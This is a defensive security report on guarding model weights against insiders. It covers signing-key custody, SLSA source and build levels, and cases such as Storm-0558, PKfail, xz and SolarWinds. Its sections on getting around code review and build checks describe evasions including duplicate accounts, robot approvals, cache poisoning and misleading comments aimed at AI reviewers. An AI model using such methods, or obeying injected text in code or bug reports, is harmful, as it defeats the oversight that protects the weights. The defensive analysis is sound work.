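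The number of custodians matters less than whether they have separate managers, devices and administrators. This is why IANA chooses its officers from separate organisations. For the same reason, several AI agents running the same model should not count as separate custodians.

### Roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is an open specification for delivering software updates safely even if an attacker steals some of the keys. It requires separate signatures from separate keys, which the updating machine counts, so nobody has to split or combine a key. Two signatures from the same key count once. TUF divides authority among four main roles, each with its own keys and threshold:

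- The root role states which keys the other roles may use. Its own keys should stay offline.
- The targets role signs a list of the files that machines may install, with their sizes and hashes. It can delegate some of those files to other keys.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all such lists, so that an attacker cannot combine an old list with a new one.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest, so a machine can tell when someone is withholding updates.

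Only the timestamp key has to be online, where an automated process uses it. Stealing it would not let an attacker make a machine install a file of their choice. If an attacker obtains enough root keys, the specification says it is safest to assume that the attacker already controls the affected machines, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

TUF forbids online keys for any role that machines ultimately trust for the files they install. This conflicts with common practice, because a pipeline that automatically signs each release uses what TUF defines as an online key. The invented developer could follow the rule by requiring two of four release managers to sign the list for each new image. This would add perhaps an hour to a release, but an intruder who controlled the pipeline would have to deceive two people to ship an image.

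Limiting what each key can sign reduces the damage further. The developer could use one key for kernels, another for serving software and a third for configuration, and have hosts refuse a signature from the wrong key. It could also make the keys short-lived. Sigstore, a free signing service used by many open-source projects, issues certificates that last only minutes, so developers have no long-term key to lose. But a time limit works only if the code checks it correctly, and Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

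### How Microsoft lost a signing key

In May and June 2023 hackers read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a Microsoft key for signing login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. The key did not sign software, but the failures behind its loss could happen with any signing key. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, examines those failures.

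Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys in this system by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped manual replacement entirely after a major outage linked to the process. The system had no automatic alert for the age of active keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking code let it open business and government mailboxes too. The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

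Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider had copied the key when it was created. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. By the end of the review Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. An owner that cannot explain how a key was stolen cannot be sure that it has fixed the weakness or that no other keys are missing.

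The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended storing keys in isolation, in HSMs where practical, and replacing them automatically and often, for example every month. It also wanted cloud companies to log all access to private keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. To guard against stolen keys, it recommended a check that Google uses for many login credentials. Google records these credentials in a database when it issues them and accepts only those that appear there, so a forged credential fails even if its signature is valid. Hosts could likewise reject any image that the signing service has no record of signing.

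Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into HSMs with automatic rotation, and moved the service that signs consumer tokens to virtual machines with encrypted memory, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft says that by November 2025 it had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for its business login system to similar protection. These measures make it much harder to copy a key, but they do less against an administrator who can change what the signing service will sign.

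### Rotation without an outage

Replacing a key is risky when many machines have to be updated to trust the new one. The DNS root key was meant to change every three years, but it changed for only the second time on 11 October 2026. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and an upgrade to new HSMs. It says the first change, in 2018, came a year late because many network operators had not prepared for it.

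ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before signing with it, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Some systems had problems after the change anyway, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The invented developer can replace its image-signing keys more easily because its hosts store only the root public key. Each month the custodians use the root key to sign a certificate for a new image-signing key, and the developer ships that certificate with the image. Each host checks the certificate and then the image, so nobody has to change a setting on 5,000 machines.

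The host must also enforce the expiry date, and early start-up code often has no reliable clock. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) of the security company Binarly scanned 21,610 firmware images that used a particular Intel integrity check and found an expired certificate in more than 67 percent of them. They do not consider this a security problem in itself, but the finding suggests that an expiry date alone often changes nothing.

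### Leaked firmware keys

In April 2023 a ransomware group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published 1.5 TB of its data. The data included 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products, and four private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which affected 116. Boot Guard checks the earliest firmware against a hash that the manufacturer has permanently fused into the hardware. MSI could not easily change that hash on machines it had already sold, and Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025. That year they also found two more such keys, unencrypted, in an update package for devices made by Clevo.

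PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, involved test keys that nobody should have used in products. The firmware supplier AMI gave customers test versions of the platform key, and some manufacturers shipped them. The platform key is the master key of secure boot on most PCs and servers, and its holder can change which other keys the machine accepts. In December 2022, someone working for several manufacturers put the private half of one test key in a public code repository. This undermined secure boot on more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro, according to *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024).

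Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives a wider count of 813 products with untrusted test keys. Some of the keys had "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, directs owners to firmware updates and to a tool that replaces the platform key. When Binarly looked again in spring 2025, it found no affected devices among those released that year.

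Similar mistakes affect server components whose code the developer cannot sign. On some Supermicro servers, Matrosov and Pagani found a BMC start-up program signed with a key labelled as an untrusted test key. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked, which the researchers accept, and that it was as well protected as its production keys, which they dispute. Google researchers found that AMD processors used an example key from a published US standard when checking microcode, so a privileged attacker could forge updates that the processor would accept.

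A developer's quorum does not protect against such keys. But the invented developer can read the public keys that each new server trusts, compare them with lists of known leaks, and refuse delivery if one matches. It should do this before installing any weights, because a fused key may be impossible to replace later.

### Revocation and rollback protection

Revoking a key or file tells machines to stop trusting it. Secure boot does this with a deny list, which works only if it is complete and reaches every machine. In late 2026, attackers on Central Asian diplomatic networks used validly signed, unrevoked start-up files to bypass secure boot on Windows computers, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). The computers had Windows' security updates but lacked the revocations.

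Even the official lists can differ. Matrosov and Pagani found that the list from the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the firmware standard, lacked entries in Microsoft's version. Manufacturers who relied on the forum's list left a publicly known bypass open for more than six months. The researchers also found a flawed start-up module signed with the Microsoft key for starting Linux, which gives the invented developer another reason to remove that key from its hosts.

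Rollback protection blocks all old versions at once. Each image carries a security version number v, and the host keeps a minimum m in fuses or other protected storage, where it can only increase. The host starts an image only if v ≥ m. Suppose the developer finds a serious flaw in its kernel and fixes it in an image with version 8. Once hosts raise m to 8, they won't start any earlier image, even one with a valid signature, so a deployment-policy owner can no longer reinstall an old image to exploit the flaw.

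This conflicts with the ability to undo a faulty release. If the hosts raise m as soon as they start version 8, and version 8 proves unstable, the developer can't return to version 7. A sensible compromise is to wait until the new image has run well for a few days, although the flawed older version remains usable until then. The developer should also raise the security version only for security fixes, so that it can still reverse ordinary releases.

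The counter needs protection, since an insider who got one image signed with an enormous version number could stop every host from accepting normal releases. The Update Framework lists the update-system equivalent as a fast-forward attack. The developer can prevent this by having the signing service reject any image that raises the version number by more than one, unless the root custodians approve. Version rules don't protect against a harmful image if it is also the newest.

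### Signatures that survive quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA private key from its public key, without access to the HSM or the custodians. No such machine is publicly known. Keys fused into hardware are an early concern because they must stay secure for as long as the hardware is in use. The operator of the DNS root can replace its new key, which still uses 2,048-bit RSA, but a server owner may not be able to replace a fused key.

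The US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved two quantum-resistant signature methods suited to firmware, LMS and XMSS, in 2020, and more general ones in 2024. The National Security Agency wants US national security systems to use only quantum-resistant signatures for software and firmware by 2030. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists quantum-resistant certificates and digital signatures among the company's changes to Windows.

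LMS and XMSS complicate key custody. Each private key contains a fixed supply of one-time keys, and anyone who sees two different files signed with the same one-time key may be able to forge a third signature. An HSM therefore has to record which one-time keys it has used. Restoring an old backup could cause some to be reused, as could the ordinary practice of copying one private key to several HSMs. A developer can instead give each HSM its own set of one-time keys under a common public key. The methods approved in 2024 do not have this problem, but hosts can use them only if their start-up code supports them, so the developer needs to ask for that support before buying the servers.

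## Requiring a second person for source changes

A well-protected signing key does not help if the pipeline uses it to sign a harmful change that one author made alone. Two-party review prevents this by requiring two trusted people to agree to a change before it enters the code the developer builds.

A malicious insider will not ask for a review that is only customary, so the source control system, which stores the code and its history, has to reject changes that lack the required approvals. It usually does this by protecting a branch, which is a named line of development such as "main". Engineers can freely change their own branches, but the system adds a new revision (a saved state of all the files) to a protected branch only if the revision meets the rules. The invented developer would build host images only from a protected branch, much as Google requires engineers to submit code before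 it can run in production. Settings and scripts would have to go through the same branch.

### The four Source levels

SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of control over source changes. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the organisation must do | What this adds against an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Everyone can identify exactly which revision went into a release |
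| 2 | Preserve the full history and record, at the time, how each revision came about | An insider cannot quietly erase a harmful change or attribute it to someone else |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules continuously on protected branches | An author cannot skip a required step, such as a test |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change on protected branches | An author cannot change the code alone |

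Only Level 4 requires a second person. A developer at Level 3 could have excellent records of a harmful change that one engineer made alone, but investigators might not read them until after the weights were stolen.

A level applies only from the revision at which the organisation adopted it, so the rule does not cover older code that nobody reviewed. The source system issues a signed statement of the level reached for each revision. The invented developer's build system could check that statement and refuse any source below Level 4.

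### What counts as two-party review

Under SLSA's definition, either the author and the reviewer are two different trusted people, or two different trusted people review the change. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change from an outside contributor therefore needs two reviewers from inside. SLSA adds three conditions:

- The approval must cover the final revision. If the author edits the change during review, someone has to review the edits as well.
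- The approval applies in one context, usually one repository and branch. Code that colleagues approved for an experiment needs a new approval before it enters the main branch.
- The source system must show reviewers clearly what would change, normally by displaying the old and new text side by side.

SLSA recommends but does not require that reviews cover the security-relevant properties of the code. Its basic rule lets any trusted person review a change, even someone who has never worked on that part of the code. SLSA also describes a stricter, optional control. Each part of the code has named experts who must approve changes to it, and any later edit cancels their approvals. The invented developer could apply this control only to the code that opens network connections, loads drivers or handles the keys to the weights.

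### Ways around the rule

An insider who cannot ignore the rule may still be able to satisfy it without a real review by a second person. SLSA's list of threats and Boost Security's *SLSA dip*, which examines the code-hosting service GitHub, describe the main methods and how to block them.

The simplest way around a second-person requirement is to hold two accounts, propose a change with one and approve it with the other. Boost Security notes that where colleagues rarely meet in person, an attacker might persuade an administrator to add a nonexistent employee. An attacker can also steal a real colleague's account, and people may question changes less if the account belongs to someone senior. An early draft of SLSA made the organisation responsible for matching every account to a real person. A company can do most of this by requiring everyone to log in through its own identity system, with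 one account each.

Robot accounts offer the same opportunity. In GitHub organisations created before January 2022, automated workflows could approve changes by default. An author could include a workflow in a harmful change, and the workflow would approve the change as soon as the author submitted it. Administrators can switch this permission off. SLSA tells organisations to track everyone who can both review code and control a robot. It suggests barring robots from writing and reviewing code, or requiring more human reviews where they do.

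Exceptions to the rule are another weakness. SLSA gives the example of a company that exempts documentation, defined as any file whose name ends in ".md". An attacker submits a harmful program called help.md without review and later induces someone to run it. SLSA recommends removing such exceptions. For an inference host, an exemption for "configuration only" would be much worse, because a setting can do as much harm as a program.

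An author can also get a harmless change approved and then edit it. GitHub can cancel existing approvals whenever someone edits a change, but this does not stop a reviewer from adding harmful code to a colleague's change and then approving it. In October 2022 GitHub introduced a setting that prevents this by requiring someone other than the last editor to approve the latest version.

Even in an unedited change, an attacker can hide harmful code by submitting one revision that adds it and a second that removes it, so that the comparison shown to the reviewer doesn't include it. The harmful revision remains in the repository, where someone could select it later. To prevent this, the source system can combine each approved change into a single new revision. Release tags, the labels that tell a build system which revision to use, need protection too, because by default anyone who can write to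 a GitHub repository can attach a tag to an unreviewed revision.

Some changes are difficult for a reviewer to read. SLSA gives the example of an altered image file that appears only as raw binary data, and suggests that the system display the picture and its embedded information. This does not help much with firmware or compiled driver libraries. For those, the invented developer could compile the file from reviewed source, or check that its hash matches the supplier's signed release. Boost Security adds that an attacker can bury a few bad lines among thousands of good ones, or add a library that the attacker secretly controls. It recommends accepting only small changes and trusted libraries.

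Administrators pose the hardest problem because they can switch the review rule off, add a change and switch the rule on again. Boost Security recommends having as few administrators as possible and keeping the settings in files, so that a change to the rules goes through review like any other. SLSA also requires rules to be enforced continuously. If a rule lapses, its record starts again from a new revision, so a build system can reject whatever entered the branch while the rule was off.

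However, whoever runs the source control system might falsify that record. SLSA describes an employee of a hosting service who sends a harmful version of the code to one build system and the normal version to everyone else. The developer has to ask how the service restrains its staff, for example with two-person approval and logging. If the invented developer runs its own system, it needs to place the same restraints on its five repository administrators.

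### Collusion, disguise and approval without reading

SLSA lists three threats to code review that it does not currently address. Two trusted people may collude, an author may disguise a harmful change as benign, or a reviewer may approve a change without reading it. Against collusion, SLSA suggests requiring more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns that each addition brings less benefit. Boost Security sees no good solution for reviewers who approve changes without reading them, beyond checking who tends to approve too quickly and reminding them to take care.

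An author who can choose the reviewer gains a great deal. Suppose the invented developer lets 400 people approve any change, and each of them has an independent 2 percent chance of being someone who approves without reading. All these figures are illustrative. The probability that at least one such person exists is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰ = 0.9997, or 99.97 percent

An insider who knows their colleagues' habits can almost certainly find one who will approve a change without reading it. If the source system assigns the reviewer at random, the insider has a 2 percent chance of getting such a reviewer on each attempt. The chance of getting at least one rises to 18 percent after ten attempts and just over half after 35, but nearly all of those attempts would send a harmful change to someone who reads it. Random assignment also makes collusion harder, because a single accomplice among the 400 would have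 only a 0.25 percent chance of being assigned a particular change.

A randomly chosen reviewer may not understand the code, so the developer could instead draw from a group of, say, 20 people who know that part of the system. An accomplice in the group would then receive the change 5 percent of the time, which is less safe than drawing from a larger group but still far safer than letting the author choose. For the most sensitive code, the developer could draw two reviewers. The chance that both approve the change without reading it is 0.04 percent, provided that neither relies on the other to read it.

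### How often reviewers notice a flaw

A reviewer who reads every line may still miss the problem. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested this with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the study was about security.

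The researchers planted one of two flaws in the code. One was SQL injection, a flaw described in textbooks, in which the program inserts a user's text directly into a database query and so lets an attacker add commands. The other let users benefit by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

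The last column of the table combines these results with the illustrative 2 percent of reviewers who do not read the change. If u is that share and m is the share of readers who miss the flaw, a flawed change passes one randomly assigned reviewer with probability u + (1 − u)m.

| Planted flaw | Missed at first | Still missed after the warning | Illustrative chance of passing one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
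| SQL injection | 28 of 80 (35%) | 15 of 80 (19%) | 36%, or 20% with a warning |
| Negative number | 52 of 66 (79%) | 45 of 66 (68%) | 79%, or 69% with a warning |

On these figures, reviewers who read the change carefully but miss the flaw are a much larger problem than reviewers who do not read it. Adding a second reviewer with the same abilities would reduce the 79 percent only to about 63 percent.

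Telling reviewers what to look for is an easier improvement. In a later experiment, *Less is More* (2022), developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. Of those not told to, 79 percent missed that the code protected passwords with MD5, a method long known to be broken. Many said they lacked the knowledge or had focused on other aspects of the code.

These percentages do not apply directly to changes in an inference host's software, because the participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code and the flaws resembled ordinary mistakes. A colleague who knows the serving software might immediately question a new network connection, but an insider would disguise a change more carefully than the researchers did.

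Evidence from real projects on whether review improves security is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that review reduces security bugs. They also cite work on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, that contradicts earlier findings about the benefits of more reviewers. Only about 1 percent of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws. Review is probably better at deterring insiders than at detecting a well-disguised change, because insiders must show their change to a colleague and leave a record of it.

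### The Linux "hypocrite commits" and the xz backdoor

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested Linux kernel reviewers without telling them. Under false names, they submitted a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced memory errors. They called these "hypocrite commits". Accounts differ on whether review caught every flawed patch, but the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that the kernel's developers had rejected or ignored all the invalid ones.

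The experiment angered the developers, and in April 2021, after more faulty patches arrived from the university, a senior maintainer banned its contributions. Volunteers rechecked hundreds of the university's earlier changes, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The experiment used only a handful of patches, too few to estimate a detection rate. The senders were also strangers to the project, and an employee whose colleagues trust them would probably face less suspicion.

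The xz backdoor shows how someone can abuse that trust. xz is compression software that most Linux systems include. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful changes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then the harmful versions had reached mainly test editions of the large Linux distributions.

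Jia Tan could add code without anyone else's approval, so an enforced two-party rule would have been an obstacle, but it might not have stopped the attack. Most of the harmful code was in binary files that looked like test data, which a reviewer could not have read. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the repository, so reviewing every source change would not have revealed it.

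An attacker could not have used this backdoor on an inference host without remote login, but the same method could work with any library in the host image. SLSA grades a product separately from the libraries it uses, so the invented developer could reach Level 4 for its own code and still import a harmful release of a library. To prevent that, the developer would have to copy each library's source into its own repository and review every update as if an employee had written it.

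### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most new code at some leading developers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's new production code.

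This puts pressure on reviewers. If each of the invented developer's 300 authors submits two changes a day, its 400 approvers must each review an average of 1.5 a day. If agents raise submissions to ten per author, that average rises to 7.5, and approving without reading becomes more tempting. These figures are illustrative too.

Using an AI agent can also make one person's decision look like two. An engineer asks an agent to write a change, the agent submits it under its own account, and the engineer approves it. The source system records two accounts, but only one person has agreed to the change. SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, so a second person has to approve. The invented developer can enforce this by recording who instructed each agent and not counting that person as the independent reviewer.

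SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot", which may add changes without two-party review, with no time limit. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined tasks, and whose identity and code nobody can influence alone. A program that copies code from one repository to another could qualify, but a coding agent that takes instructions from a single engineer does not. Even if two people controlled the agent's model and standing instructions, anyone who could write a bug report or code comment that the agent reads might still influence it.

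The exception also conflicts with SLSA's own list of threats, which calls for two people to review all changes, "even changes authored by robots". SLSA names Dependabot, a robot that updates a project's libraries to newer versions, as one candidate for the exception. Such a robot could have imported the xz backdoor without anyone reviewing the change. The stricter rule is better for anything that goes into a host image.

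### When AI reviews the code

AI review could fix several weaknesses found in the experiments. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, and a developer can tell it to look for security problems each time. There is good evidence that AI finds accidental bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 produce 16 sets of fixes for one of the company's programs.

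AI's success at finding accidental bugs does not show how well it detects malicious changes, because an insider with access to the same AI reviewer can revise a change until it passes. Boost Security expects attackers to test their code in advance against older automated scanners in the same way. A weakness in one AI model could affect every review it performs, whereas human reviewers vary in what they notice. A malicious author could also write code comments that mislead the model about what the code does.

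A sensible arrangement lets AI reviewers block a change or require more human review, but never lets them replace one of the two people. If the AI misses an attack, the developer is then no worse off than without it, as long as the human reviewers do not review less carefully because the AI approved the change. To measure what the AI reviewer adds, the developer would need to test it on deliberately disguised attacks whose authors could practise against it.

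### What machine-checked proofs can add

A more ambitious idea is to require a mathematical proof of some properties instead of relying on a reviewer's judgement. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. A mistaken or deliberately misleading proof does little harm, because a small, trusted program checks each step and rejects anything invalid. The objection used to be that proofs took too much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

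Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how far the cost of formal verification has fallen. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for failures by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of varied inputs. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them.

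The team automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements for Claude to prove, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In simplified form, each statement is:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, program(x) ends normally

Ending normally means that the program does not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks. The proofs cover 239 test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET reports that in the process Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in the widely used library libexpat.

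This could help the invented developer considerably, since its host image contains many such libraries and an insider could plant a memory error that looks like an honest mistake. If the build required a fresh proof for every version, it would reject any such error in the code the proof covered. Because the proof applies to compiled code, it does not depend on the compiler.

But the proofs apply to single-threaded test programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers use other processors, and serving software handles many requests at once. Work on the x86 processors common in servers is at an earlier stage. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux process running an x86 program. The security firm Zellic believes this is the first such proof to be published. None of these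 proofs covers the accelerator kernels that do arithmetic on the weights.

Proving the absence of crashes also wouldn't detect theft, because a program could read the weights, send them to an outside address and end normally while still satisfying Anthropic's statement. Noninterference, the confidentiality property that AWS proved for its Nitro Isolation Engine, would be too strict for serving software, because a model's answers have to depend on its weights. The developer would need a property between these two, such as that the program sends data only to a fixed list of addresses and in a fixed format. Even then, an insider might hide pieces of the weights inside permitted answers.

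More specific security properties can be proved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the main software library of the encrypted messaging system Signal. They proved, among other things, that the library authenticates the people communicating and that stealing current keys does not expose earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on only about 26,000 lines of trusted material, which state the properties and describe how the processor behaves. People have to check the trusted lines, because the proof checker cannot determine whether they describe what the developer wants.

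Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a formal-verification company, argue that now that AI makes proofs easy to produce, the main difficulty is choosing and specifying the right properties to prove. An insider could propose a slightly weaker specification, such as a list of permitted addresses with one extra entry, and the harmful program would then have a valid proof. The hypothetical developer should therefore review changes to specifications most strictly, using two randomly assigned experts who know to look for sabotage.

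## Building where the author cannot interfere

Reviewers approve source code, but hosts run the software built from it. An insider who can interfere with the build can add code that no reviewer sees. The developer therefore needs a build platform that lets authors request builds but gives them no other way to influence the result.

### How a build platform works

SLSA's model of a build has four steps. For the invented developer's serving software, they would be:

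1. An engineer or an automatic trigger requests a build. The request names the repository, the branch and the file of build instructions. SLSA calls such values external parameters.
2. The control plane, which manages all builds on the platform, interprets the request, fetches the source and starts a clean virtual machine.
3. That virtual machine, the build environment, follows the instructions. It downloads libraries, compiles the code, runs the tests and packages the result as an image.
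4. The control plane produces the image's provenance, the record of the source, build steps and builder behind it.

SLSA treats the control plane as trusted, but not the engineer who requests the build. The build environment runs instructions and tests authors wrote, so an author can run almost anything in it. Anything authors must not touch has to stay in the control plane, above all the key that signs provenance. This key is separate from the one that signs host images. The service that signs images can check the provenance first and refuse to sign if something is wrong.

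### The three Build levels

SLSA's *Build* grades platforms by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the platform must do | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance that identifies the finished file by its hash and describes how the platform built it | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong revision |
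| 2 | Run builds on a hosted service, not on an engineer's own computer, and have that service generate and sign the provenance | Changes to the file or its provenance after the build |
| 3 | Isolate builds from one another and keep the signing secret out of the build environment | Tampering during the build by an author, another build or someone with stolen credentials |

Level 1 provenance may be unsigned, so anyone who can edit the record can forge it. Level 2 requires some protection against forgery but sets no minimum strength. SLSA says Level 2 deters people who could be fired or prosecuted. An insider who has decided to steal model weights has already accepted those risks, so the invented developer should require Level 3 for everything in its host image.

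The developer must also check which machines the level covers. Many companies connect their own computers to a hosted build service, for example to test on accelerators. If those computers help produce the provenance, they must meet the same requirements as the service.

### Reading a provenance record

The record below follows SLSA's format in simplified form, with invented values and shortened hashes. It describes one build of the developer's serving software.

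```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "serving-image", "sha256": "5e1f..." }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "container-image-v1",
    "externalParameters": {
      "repository": "serving",
      "branch": "main",
      "instructions": "release.yaml"
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      { "name": "serving source", "gitCommit": "7c20..." },
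      { "name": "base image", "sha256": "b94d..." }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": { "id": "image-builder-level-3" },
    "metadata": { "invocationId": "48213" }
  }
}
```

The record provides protection only when a program, the verifier, compares it with expected values. The verifier first checks that the signature comes from a key it recognises for this builder. It then checks that the hash under "subject" matches the image it has received. Otherwise, an insider could attach the provenance of a good image to a bad one.

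Next, the verifier looks up the builder in its own list, which gives the highest level it accepts from each trusted platform. The words "level-3" in its name are not evidence that the builder meets Level 3, and the verifier may trust it only to Level 2.

Finally, the verifier compares the build type and every external parameter with the values it expects for this image. It should reject any parameter it does not recognise. These checks are practical only if there are few parameters, so SLSA recommends keeping compiler settings in the repository, where they go through code review, and recording only the repository and branch as parameters. A record that listed every command would change with each build, and nobody could say in advance what it should contain.

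The list of expected values needs protection too. If one person could add a second permitted repository to the list, that person could build from that repository and pass every check. SLSA suggests two-party review for changes to the list.

### One author against the platform

Suppose one of the invented developer's 300 authors wants to ship serving software that copies the weights, and expects a reviewer to question the change. The author could leave the code on a personal branch, which needs no approval, and ask the official platform to build that branch. The platform would build it and accurately record the branch, and the verifier would reject the image because it accepts only builds from "main". The verifier can check the branch from Level 1, but the author could edit an unsigned record, so the check works against an insider only from Level 2.

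The author might instead build the approved source with an unapproved setting. SLSA gives the example of requesting a build with a compiler option that replaces part of the program. A verifier would reject the unexpected parameter if the provenance listed it. Level 2 allows the provenance to omit some parameters, but Level 3 requires a complete list.

Some platforms let a project's owners log in to a running build to debug it. An author with that access could swap a source file just before compilation, and the provenance would look normal. At Level 3, a platform that offers this access must record its use as an external parameter, so the image fails verification.

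An author can also interfere with a build indirectly, through its cache. Compiling accelerator kernels can take hours, so the serving team will want to reuse earlier results. Suppose the cache identifies each result only by the hash of its source file. The author compiles the approved file that checks users' permissions, but with an option that makes every check succeed, and the platform stores the result. The next official build reuses that result because the source file is the same. Level 3 requires a build to give the same output with or without the cache. SLSA suggests identifying each result by everything that went into it, including the compiler and its options, and letting only the control plane write to the cache.

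An author who had the provenance key could sign a false record for any image. Level 3 prevents this by keeping the key out of the build environment's reach. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk hosted by the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes how the code-hosting service GitLab does this. GitLab's central application writes and signs the provenance after the build job has finished, so a compromised job never has access to the token needed for signing.

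No Build level stops a platform administrator. SLSA states that Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider who runs the platform, such as one of the invented developer's four build-platform administrators. To judge how far to trust Level 3 provenance from that platform, an assessor can ask how many employees have such access, what each could change alone, whether a second person must approve privileged actions, and how long a compromised build machine could stay in use.

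SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, would reduce the trust placed in administrators by applying measured boot to the build machines. At the draft's second level, the platform checks each machine's boot loader, kernel, files and build program against expected hashes before giving it any work. This helps against stolen administrator credentials, provided the machine has no remote-maintenance software. The third level adds hardware memory protection, such as SEV-SNP, so that the cloud provider's administrators cannot easily interfere either. Both levels still depend on the control plane being trustworthy, so the developer would need two-person approval for changes to it.

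### Approved sabotage and borrowed code

Isolating builds does not make up for a weak review. A Level 3 platform faithfully builds the source it receives, so if a reviewer approves a disguised backdoor, the provenance will still correctly list the repository, branch and builder.

SLSA places no requirements on the build instructions. An approved build may, for example, send part of its work to an outside machine and use whatever comes back. The platform will not catch such instructions, so the developer's reviewers need to notice and reject them.

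Build levels, like Source levels, do not extend to dependencies. A serving image can reach Level 3 while containing hundreds of libraries with no provenance. Even the image's own provenance may not list every dependency at Level 3. SLSA excludes dependencies because a company would otherwise have to wait for all its suppliers to reach the same level, then for their suppliers, and so on down to the compilers.

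Software that never becomes part of the image can still alter it. SLSA describes a tampered version of tar, a common packaging tool, that adds a backdoor to every program it packs. A library that the build loads only for testing could do the same if the tests can write to the build output. The invented developer can run its tests on a separate machine that receives a copy of the finished image and cannot send a changed one back. It should also check the provenance of its compilers and other build tools, as it does for the libraries it ships.

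### How SolarWinds signed altered software

The attack on SolarWinds shows how little users can learn about a build from its signature. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's systems in 2019 or earlier, according to SecurityWeek. They reached the automated system that built Orion and first tested whether they could change a release. In October 2019 SolarWinds sent customers an update that contained the hackers' test code, Krebs on Security (2021) reports.

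By February 2020 the hackers were using a program on the build system to insert a backdoor. *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, analyses this program. The program waited for a build of Orion to start, then replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor. The compiler processed that file with all the others, and the program then restored the original. SolarWinds' normal release process signed the finished software and delivered it as an ordinary update.

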